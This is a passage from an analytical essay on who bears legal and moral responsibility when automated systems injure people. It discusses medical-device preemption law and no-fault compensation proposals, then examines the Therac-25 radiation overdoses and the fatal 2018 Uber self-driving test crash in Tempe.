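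The decision depended on how the FDA had reviewed the catheter. Twelve years earlier, in Medtronic v. Lohr, the Court had allowed Lora Lohr to sue after the lead of her Medtronic pacemaker failed and she too suffered a heart block. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead under a shorter procedure, known as 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This clearance creates no federal requirements specific to the device, so state law had nothing to conflict with. Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* notes that Lohr left open whether the more rigorous premarket approval would create them. By the Court's figures, the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on an average application for premarket approval and about 20 on a clearance.

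A patient therefore has broader rights to sue the maker of a device that the FDA examined less closely. That makes sense if expert review substitutes for lawsuits, but few patients know which procedure their implant went through. The distinction also matters for medical AI. The great majority of AI-enabled devices on the American market came through the shorter procedure, so their makers generally can't rely on Riegel.

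### An injured patient looks for a defendant

Suppose a 45-year-old carpenter has an implanted defibrillator because an inherited disease puts him at risk of sudden death. As he carries boards up a staircase, his heart rate climbs to 185, and the device misclassifies the fast rhythm as ventricular tachycardia and shocks him. He falls onto his apprentice, and both men injure their spines. The carpenter isn't to blame for the shock, because he has no warning of it and no control over it.

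He would naturally sue the maker first. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* gives one version of design-defect law, under which he would have to show that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, and that leaving out this alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. If a competitor's algorithm would have recognised the exertion, he has a promising case. But Riegel bars the claim, because the FDA approved this algorithm and a verdict for him would mean that the maker should have used another.

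A claim that the maker gave too little warning has the same problem if the FDA approved the wording. The learned intermediary doctrine also limits these claims, because it usually lets a maker satisfy its duty by warning the doctor, who must then inform the patient. *Core Legal Challenges for Medical 3D Printing in the EU* describes this doctrine in European and British law, and most American states have a version of it.

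The carpenter still has a claim if his ICD departed from the approved design, for instance because a factory fault corrupted its sensing circuit. Lawyers call this a parallel claim, because state law then requires only what federal law already required. The Drug and Device Law Blog, which takes the makers' side, describes such claims as essentially all that survived Riegel. In Wieder v. Advanced Bionics, which a federal court in New York decided in March 2026, the plaintiff alleged that fluid had leaked into an approved cochlear implant and short-circuited it. To avoid dismissal under Riegel, a patient like this must connect the leak to a breach of a federal requirement, and the factory records that might prove it belong to the maker.

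An injured patient can't simply sue the maker for deceiving the FDA. In 2001 the Supreme Court held, in Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee, that policing such fraud is the FDA's job. Courts disagree about whether a patient can sue a maker for failing to tell the FDA about injuries it learned of after approval. Some allow the claim if state law independently required the maker to pass on the warning, while others reject it as a private attempt to enforce federal law.

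The apprentice faces the same limits on suing as the carpenter, because the preemption clause restricts what a state may require of a device, whoever brings the suit. These limits also apply to the pedestrian whose leg was broken in the cycling accident discussed earlier, since the RNS System also has premarket approval. Neither bystander agreed to the use of the device or benefited from it.

Something like the carpenter's case has happened on a large scale. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads because they were prone to fracture, which could cause repeated unnecessary shocks or prevent a necessary one. Thousands of patients sued. A federal judge dismissed the main body of cases under Riegel, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The appeal court said claimants were left with a narrow gap, since the conduct they sue over must violate federal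 law, but that violation can't be the only basis for their claim. Medtronic still agreed that year to settle the litigation for $268 million, so even a company with a strong preemption defence may prefer to pay.

The carpenter's doctor has no such defence, because the FDA regulates devices, not the practice of medicine. If the doctor set the ICD to treat heart rates from 170 beats per minute in a physically active man of 45 without considering the evidence since MADIT-RIT, an expert witness might well call that negligent. But if the patient had already had a dangerous rhythm at 175, the low setting may have been correct, in which case the doctor would not be liable.

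The hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence and for its own procedures. Many ICDs send data to a clinic from the patient's home. If the carpenter's device reported two earlier mistaken detections and nobody at the hospital read the reports for three weeks, he has a good claim against the hospital. Most states don't hold hospitals strictly liable for defects in the implants they supply, because they regard the hospital as providing a service rather than selling a product.

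Shah, Pathuri and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, list the maker, the healthcare provider and the regulator among those who may bear responsibility when a brain-computer interface malfunctions. In an American court, a claim against the regulator is the least likely of the three to succeed. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes discretionary policy decisions. Judging that an ICD's benefits outweigh the risk of mistaken shocks is a clear example. But in Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the family of a baby who had contracted polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. The carpenter would need evidence that the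 regulator broke such a rule.

So he may have a claim only against the doctor or the hospital, even if the algorithm contributed more to the accident than either of them. If both took reasonable care, he and his apprentice may get nothing from any of the four.

### Whether expert review should replace lawsuits

Scalia's point about juries is the best reason for preemption. Every ICD algorithm trades mistaken shocks against missed arrhythmias. A jury that hears from the carpenter may decide that the device should have been slower to shock, while a jury that hears from a widow whose husband's ICD waited too long may decide that it should have been quicker. The FDA can consider both groups of patients together, and it did something similar when it approved the children's heart pump. Verdicts that differ between states would also leave a company unsure which design to sell.

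Supporters add that fear of lawsuits can keep useful devices off the market. This is plausible for implants with few users, where one large verdict could exceed a year's revenue. But the argument supports preemption only if the FDA's review is good enough to replace lawsuits, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

Regulators approve a device before most of the evidence about its safety exists. A trial with a few hundred patients won't reliably detect a fault that appears in one lead in a thousand after five years. Makers also change approved devices many times, often with permission to do so without a new clinical trial. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead reached the market this way, as a modification of earlier leads, without first being tested in a clinical trial. Premarket approval normally requires clinical data, but patients with this lead lost the right to sue over its design without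 the benefit of such data.

A lawsuit also lets a claimant's lawyers demand internal emails and test results, whereas the FDA depends heavily on what the company sends it. If a court dismisses the case at the start, people outside the company may never see these documents. Early dismissal therefore affects answerability as well as compensation, since the carpenter may never learn why his device misread his heart.

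Drug law weakens the argument from uniformity. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a year after Riegel, the Supreme Court allowed a musician who had lost her arm to an injected drug to sue over its FDA-approved warning label. The drug statute has no equivalent to the device statute's preemption clause. Drug companies have faced differing state verdicts and still sell their products nationwide. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2008 and 2009 to give device patients similar rights, but Congress didn't pass them.

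Preemption is much easier to defend for risks that the FDA weighed than for those that came to light afterwards. The FDA weighed the rate of mistaken shocks in the original trial, but the fractures in the Sprint Fidelis leads emerged later. Riegel doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of risk, because its test is whether the FDA approved the design, not what the FDA knew about it.

Devices that learn will make the question harder. Since 2022 a maker has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, instead of seeking permission for each change. Suppose an ICD changes its own detection threshold within limits set by such a plan, and the new threshold causes the carpenter's fall. The maker will argue that by approving the limits, the FDA approved everything inside them. The carpenter will reply that nobody at the FDA considered this threshold. If courts accept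 the maker's argument, a broad plan could protect a company from liability for behaviour that neither it nor the regulator had examined. If they reject it, companies will have a reason to keep their devices from learning, even when learning would prevent mistaken shocks.

### Compensation without fault

In 2025 a group led from two Canadian universities proposed in the journal *Science* that the United States compensate people injured by high-risk brain implants without requiring proof of fault. Manufacturers would pay into a fund, with government help for small companies. According to UBC News' *New proposal aims to protect patients with high-risk brain implants*, patients with certain serious and lasting injuries, such as brain damage from a device that moves inside the skull, would qualify automatically. Panels of experts would review more complicated cases, and patients could still go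 to court.

Part of the researchers' evidence that the courts are failing patients is that only 12% of cases involving high-risk devices favoured the patient. UBC News doesn't explain how they obtained this figure, which cases they counted or whether a settlement counted as a success. A count of court rulings would record the main Sprint Fidelis litigation as a defeat for the patients, although they received $268 million. Patients also lose most malpractice trials against doctors, where there is no preemption, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show what effect Riegel had. UBC News also describes Riegel as a ruling that patients couldn't sue the makers of approved devices, which leaves out parallel claims.

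American vaccine law offers an argument for a fund that doesn't depend on the 12%. Congress set up a no-fault programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, and the same statute preempts design-defect claims against vaccine makers, as the Supreme Court held in a case discussed in *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*. People injured by vaccines gained access to a fund in exchange for losing part of their right to sue, while those injured by approved devices lost a similar right and received nothing. *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie, 2025) draws on the vaccine programme to propose a similar arrangement for patients harmed by medical AI, so that they needn't overcome the difficulties of proof in an ordinary lawsuit.

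A fund removes the need to prove fault, but somebody must still determine whether the device caused the injury. That is easy when an electrode has moved, but much harder when an implant misses a seizure or an arrhythmia that the illness caused. Paying for every missed event would make the fund a kind of insurance against the disease, while paying for none would exclude the accident that worried Kellmeyer and colleagues.

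Limiting the scheme to brain implants is also hard to justify. The carpenter's spinal injury is no less serious because his device was in his chest. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, warn against treating neural implants as exceptional, because other treatments carry many of the same risks and special rules might discourage useful development. They are particularly concerned about patients who can't keep using an implant because its maker has stopped supporting it. A right to sue is little use against a company that has run out of money, but a fund financed by the whole industry could still pay if its rules covered that kind of loss.

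Companies might take less care if they all paid the fund the same amount regardless of their safety records. The fund could charge more to makers whose devices cause more injuries, much as insurers do, and publish the figures. This would preserve some of the pressure of lawsuits, though it wouldn't force a company to disclose its internal emails.

Sweden's experience suggests that many eligible patients may not apply for compensation. Its patient insurance covers injuries from malfunctioning medical devices, but people have to file a claim. *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty*, a study of 1,998 patients, found that few of those with a serious and avoidable complication had done so. Automatic eligibility won't help a patient who doesn't know that the device injured him, so a hospital or maker that finds a fault in an implant's records would need a duty to tell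 him. The Canadian proposal is for injured patients, so it wouldn't cover the apprentice.

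## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, was made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Five American and six Canadian hospitals and clinics had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. It is the best-documented early case in which software, its programmer, an operator, a company and regulators all contributed to deaths.

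No official body ever investigated the accidents, as the computer scientist Nancy Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. Most of what is known comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, by Leveson and Turner (1993), who worked from court papers and the files of the American and Canadian regulators. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, so she wasn't a neutral observer. AECL complained to the journalist Barbara Wade Rose that the article contained errors but declined to name any, according to Rose's *Fatal Dose* (1994).

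### Six overdoses

A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation, to a small part of the body. A dose of 1,000 rads to the whole body can be fatal. Leveson and Turner give these estimates, which are uncertain because doses varied greatly between machines when clinics later simulated the faults.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
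| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Woman lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Woman's hip was ruined; she died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Woman needed skin grafts and survived |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Man became paralysed and died after five months |
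| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Man died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Man with terminal cancer died in April, partly from the overdose |

### Two faults in the software

The Therac-25 produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that converted them into X-rays, which passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light that showed the operator where the beam would fall. The great danger was that the beam would run at X-ray strength without the target and filter in its path.

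At Tyler this happened because the operator typed quickly:

1. She entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons, and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen.
2. The program treated the prescription as complete. It selected the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds had passed.
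4. The program was supposed to check for changes during the whole adjustment, but a coding error made it stop after the first short delay. The beam kept its X-ray settings.
5. A separate part of the program, which controlled the turntable, used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The software never compared the two settings, and the screen showed the corrected prescription. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, so AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it at first.

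A different software fault caused the 1987 overdose at Yakima. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a test several hundred times and added one to a counter each time. Another part of the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, while the turntable was still in the mirror position, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL fixed the fault by setting the counter to a constant nonzero value instead of adding to it.

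Rose also blames the counter for the Hamilton overdose and the first one at Yakima. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, but they say nobody can determine which error caused any of the first three.

### Why the faults could kill

An earlier AECL machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault but never hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever new students practised on it. He traced this to their unusual ways of editing the prescription. The Therac-20's interlocks, protective circuits and mechanical devices worked independently of the software and kept the beam off when the settings didn't match.

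AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 because it expected the software to do their job. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

Rose describes a test that shows how much the interlocks mattered. After AECL added hardware protection in 1987, the Yakima physicist David Judd and an AECL representative reloaded the old software and disconnected the safety devices one at a time. A new circuit that measured each pulse of radiation still shut the machine down.

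### What the operator saw

After the first overdose at Tyler, the operator's screen displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen falsely showed an underdose, with only 6 of 202 units delivered.

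The machine treated the problem as a pause, so the operator could continue by pressing "P" for "proceed". When she did, the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to get help. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door.

Pressing "P" was normal practice. The operator in Hamilton had pressed it four times while her screen showed "no dose". A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that the machine often stopped for harmless reasons and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

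The operator could start and stop each treatment, but she didn't know what the beam was doing, so she could not supervise the most important part of the treatment. The machine also delivered the overdose in less than a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. When she treated the second Tyler patient three weeks later, the intercom was working, and she heard the noise and ran in at once, but he also died.

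It would therefore be unfair to blame her for either death. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that people did blame other operators for some later radiation accidents, even though those operators couldn't see or respond to the error messages.

### The company

Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, asked AECL in June 1985 whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it couldn't. Still told Rose that when he discussed the injury with colleagues, someone from AECL phoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

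After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it couldn't reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it couldn't be sure of the cause.

In February 1986 AECL wrote to Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have burned the patient there and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Judd told Rose that the earlier promise about safety had led the staff to rule out the machine, and they investigated the patient's heating pad instead. AECL staff certainly knew about the Hamilton case by March, but according to the Tyler physicist, they told him that month that they knew of no overdoses.

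AECL has a reasonable excuse for not finding the editing fault sooner, because the fault was rare and depended on timing, and the machine had safely treated hundreds of patients at Tyler alone. But no technical difficulty prevented AECL from telling one hospital that a patient at another had been hurt. With that information, Tyler might have stopped using the machine after the first overdose there, before treating the second man.

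### Hospitals and regulators

The Tyler hospital shouldn't have treated anyone whom the operator could neither see nor hear. The Marietta patient's doctors kept sending her back for treatment on the machine that had burned her. American hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries to the FDA until 1990.

Hospital staff also did the most to find the cause. After the second overdose at Tyler, Fritz Hager, the physicist there, worked with the operator to repeat her keystrokes until "Malfunction 54" reappeared. The Hamilton clinic had hired a consultant in 1985 who recommended an independent sensor for the turntable. AECL didn't agree to install one until after the final overdose, which killed a patient because the turntable was in the wrong position.

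The FDA had let AECL sell the Therac-25 without premarket approval because it was considered substantially equivalent to older accelerators. It did the same job as those machines but lacked many of their interlocks, which turned out to be the important difference.

Canada's radiation regulator identified serious weaknesses before anyone had died. In November 1985 it asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose error, so that operators could no longer press "P" to resume treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could press it from five to three. The regulator had the legal power to insist, but the matter was still unresolved when the Tyler patients were injured.

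The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. Hospitals kept using it while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts, and the last overdose happened during this period. AECL's quality manager said that the planned changes would have prevented that overdose. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, told Rose that banning the machine would have meant telling patients they couldn't have their treatment. That is a serious argument for leaving it in use, but hospitals still should have been better informed about the risk. In February 1987 both countries' regulators had AECL advise against routine use, and that advice stood until August.

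### Who paid, who was punished and who explained

The lawsuits over the first and last overdoses were settled out of court. The Marietta patient's lawyer told Rose that AECL settled when he demanded sworn interviews with its staff. The settlement compensated his client but spared AECL from having to explain what had happened. The Tyler hospital returned its machine for a refund.

Neither Leveson and Turner nor Rose mentions a prosecution of anyone involved. The closest thing to a punishment came in 1991, when the FDA banned the medical equipment of Theratronics, which had taken over AECL's medical business. The agency lifted part of the ban later that year.

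When Rose asked AECL for interviews in 1994, a spokesman expressed regret but said the company didn't want to "rehash it". In a written statement, AECL claimed it had reacted quickly to accidents between 1986 and 1988, although three of the six accidents happened in 1985. The public got its explanation of the accidents mainly from hospital physicists and from Leveson and Turner.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

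In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for harm involving computers (summarised in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). All four help to explain the Therac-25 case, though some fit it better than others.

The first difficulty is the problem of many hands. The Therac-25's software grew out of code for the Therac-6, an older machine that AECL had built with the French company CGR, and it borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents. A company that doesn't know where its code came from will struggle to identify who is responsible for an error in it.

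The second barrier is treating bugs as inevitable, which lets developers dismiss them. Leveson and Turner agree that complex software will always contain another bug, but they conclude that engineers who know this have a duty to stop any single error from killing someone. AECL already knew how to do this, as the Therac-20 shows.

People can also blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts blamed a software error alone. AECL, however, first suspected a switch in Hamilton and then an electrical fault in Tyler. This barrier therefore describes the public discussion better than the company's defence.

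The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies own software but deny responsibility for what it does. AECL claimed ownership of the software and refused to show hospitals the source code, even after all six overdoses. Patients sued and obtained settlements, however, so AECL didn't escape liability entirely. Whether the law treats software as a product is a separate question, which matters more when the software isn't part of a machine.

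### Whether to blame the programmer

One person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, and he left AECL in 1986. AECL employees who gave evidence in one lawsuit couldn't describe his education or experience. The lawyers tried to question him, but the case settled first. Leveson and Turner couldn't identify him, and neither could Rose.

The programmer probably deserves some blame. A computer engineering professor told Rose that he routinely warned undergraduates about the kind of counter that failed at Yakima. The program also let several tasks read and change the same data without proper coordination, which made timing errors likely. If the programmer knew that his code had replaced the interlocks, he should have asked another engineer to review it, but no one knows whether he did.

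Blaming the programmer alone would be unfair, though. AECL made one person responsible for software that could kill, kept few records of its design and tested it mostly as part of the whole machine. There is no evidence that he chose to remove the interlocks. He may not have written the faulty editing code, because CGR's employees had adapted the Therac-20 software and AECL reused parts of it. Blaming him alone would also have achieved little, since another programmer could have corrected the editing fault and left the counter unchanged.

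Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they don't deserve blame, because of their special connection to what they made. This argument applies fairly well to the programmer, who could have explained what he had assumed about the hardware and whether anyone had checked his work. But AECL held the records and knew his name, so he could hardly have given a full account without its help.

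The Therac-25 didn't learn, so the earlier argument for a responsibility gap has little force here. Many people were responsible, but AECL deserves most of the blame. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a set of teaching materials, correctly argues that safety was a property of the whole system of people and equipment, including the unplugged camera. But AECL designed the machine, chose to omit the interlocks and received injury reports from several hospitals. It had far more control than the operator or the programmer, and by March 1986 it knew more about the danger than any hospital did.

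## The Uber crash in Tempe and the driver who was charged

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. Unlike the Therac-25's operators, who could not see what the beam was doing, Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds, but she was looking down for most of that time. She is the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

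The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the most detailed account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones. It doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

### The last six seconds

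Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also treated anything in the "other" class as stationary.

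| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Class changes to "other", stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Class changes to vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Still a vehicle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Class switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
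| 2.6 | 45 | Class changes to bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Still a bicycle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Class changes to "other", partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay before braking begins |
| About 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
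| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it erased the record of her movement. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to make a new prediction, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

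Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required unusually hard braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

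Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the limit would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, but the delay began only 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking from that point would have reduced the car's speed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, to about 35 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph.

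The Volvo's own emergency braking had a much better chance of avoiding Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

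While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on it throughout the drive. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber provided for recording events, but its data showed no use at that time. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a staff messaging program on her work phone.

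Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than the dashboard video suggests. The video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable, but the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking in time to prevent it.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

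Uber relied on the driver most in emergencies, when its software delayed braking. In the months before the crash, the company had also made her less likely to respond.

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, along with a tablet to make recording easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The change removed a second person who could have noticed hazards and would probably have objected to the television show. It also meant that the driver had to look away from the road to touch the tablet.

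Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did, they found rule-breaking. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers violating its ban on phone use, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

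The company also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently tracked the person as a pedestrian, which it failed to do with Herzberg.

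Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash, so Uber could have solved them before testing at 45 mph. The division that ran the tests had no safety department, no formal safety plan, and nobody whose only job was safety. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

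When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also rewrote the software, and in Uber's own simulation the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Companies often make improvements after an accident, so these changes don't prove that Uber was negligent earlier, but it could have used a chime and a second employee before the crash.

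### The Board's findings and Arizona's part

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

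The Board's ranking was meant to explain how the crash happened and how to prevent another, though it can give the impression that Vasquez was mostly to blame. None of the Board's six recommendations was about individual drivers. Two asked the federal road safety agency to require and evaluate safety reports from companies, and two asked Arizona to examine applications before allowing tests. The other two were for Uber and an association of state vehicle authorities.

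Arizona had left oversight of testing almost entirely to the companies. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the car met certain conditions. Uber submitted nothing, because the order required no declaration if a person was in the car. The state treated a driver's presence as a sufficient safeguard without asking whether she was alone, how the company supervised her, or what the software required her to do.

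California required a permit and special training for test drivers. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber tested there before the crash, but it later asked for either a second person or extra driver training at speeds above 25 mph. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly studied whether such rules prevented crashes. Federal regulators requested safety reports but didn't require or assess them, and by late 2019 only 16 companies had sent one, although 62 had permission to test in California alone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but when the NTSB published its report 20 months later, another company could still test there just as Uber had.

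### One prosecution and one settlement

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) concluded in March that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that the office gave no further reasons. The office also said that Tempe police should investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*).

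The conflict of interest ended when Uber was cleared, so the case went back to the Maricopa County prosecutors, who had stepped aside because of their links to the company. They then prosecuted the driver, an Uber employee. There is no evidence that those links influenced the charge, but under this arrangement no single office weighed the company's conduct and the driver's together when deciding whom to charge.

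In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour.

To convict someone of negligent homicide, Arizona prosecutors must prove that the defendant caused a death. Endangerment, to which Vasquez pleaded guilty instead, means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. She therefore admitted taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives, but no court ruled on how far she, rather than Uber, had caused Herzberg's death. Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* nevertheless presented the plea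 as the answer to the long debate about who was to blame.

The prosecutors did not explain why they didn't charge Uber. One likely reason is the problem of many hands. Different people probably decided to discard the tracking history, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second employee, and each could defend the decision by pointing to the remaining safeguards. Vasquez's failure was one person's conduct, and it was recorded on video.

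Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019). The settlement compensated the family but avoided a public trial. Unlike the Therac-25 patients, the public still got a full official explanation within two years, because the NTSB had investigators, access to the company's data and a duty to publish.

### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

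*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied well-known accidents and their press coverage. It introduced the term for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design. In the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish criticises the common assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine, because shared control is more complicated in practice.

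Vasquez had more control than this idea assumes. She could have taken over at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel, and she needed no technical knowledge to see a woman with a bicycle. But the software did not show her that it kept reclassifying Herzberg or had suspended braking, and its only alarm came a fifth of a second before the impact. She also had no control over whether Uber gave her a colleague or left the Volvo's automatic braking on.

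The argument for blaming Vasquez is strong because Uber paid her to watch the road and she didn't. Uber's rules forbade phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed in a separate statement that she knew the phone rule. It isn't clear that laws giving users of approved self-driving cars immunity from prosecution would have protected her, since her job was to supervise an unfinished one.

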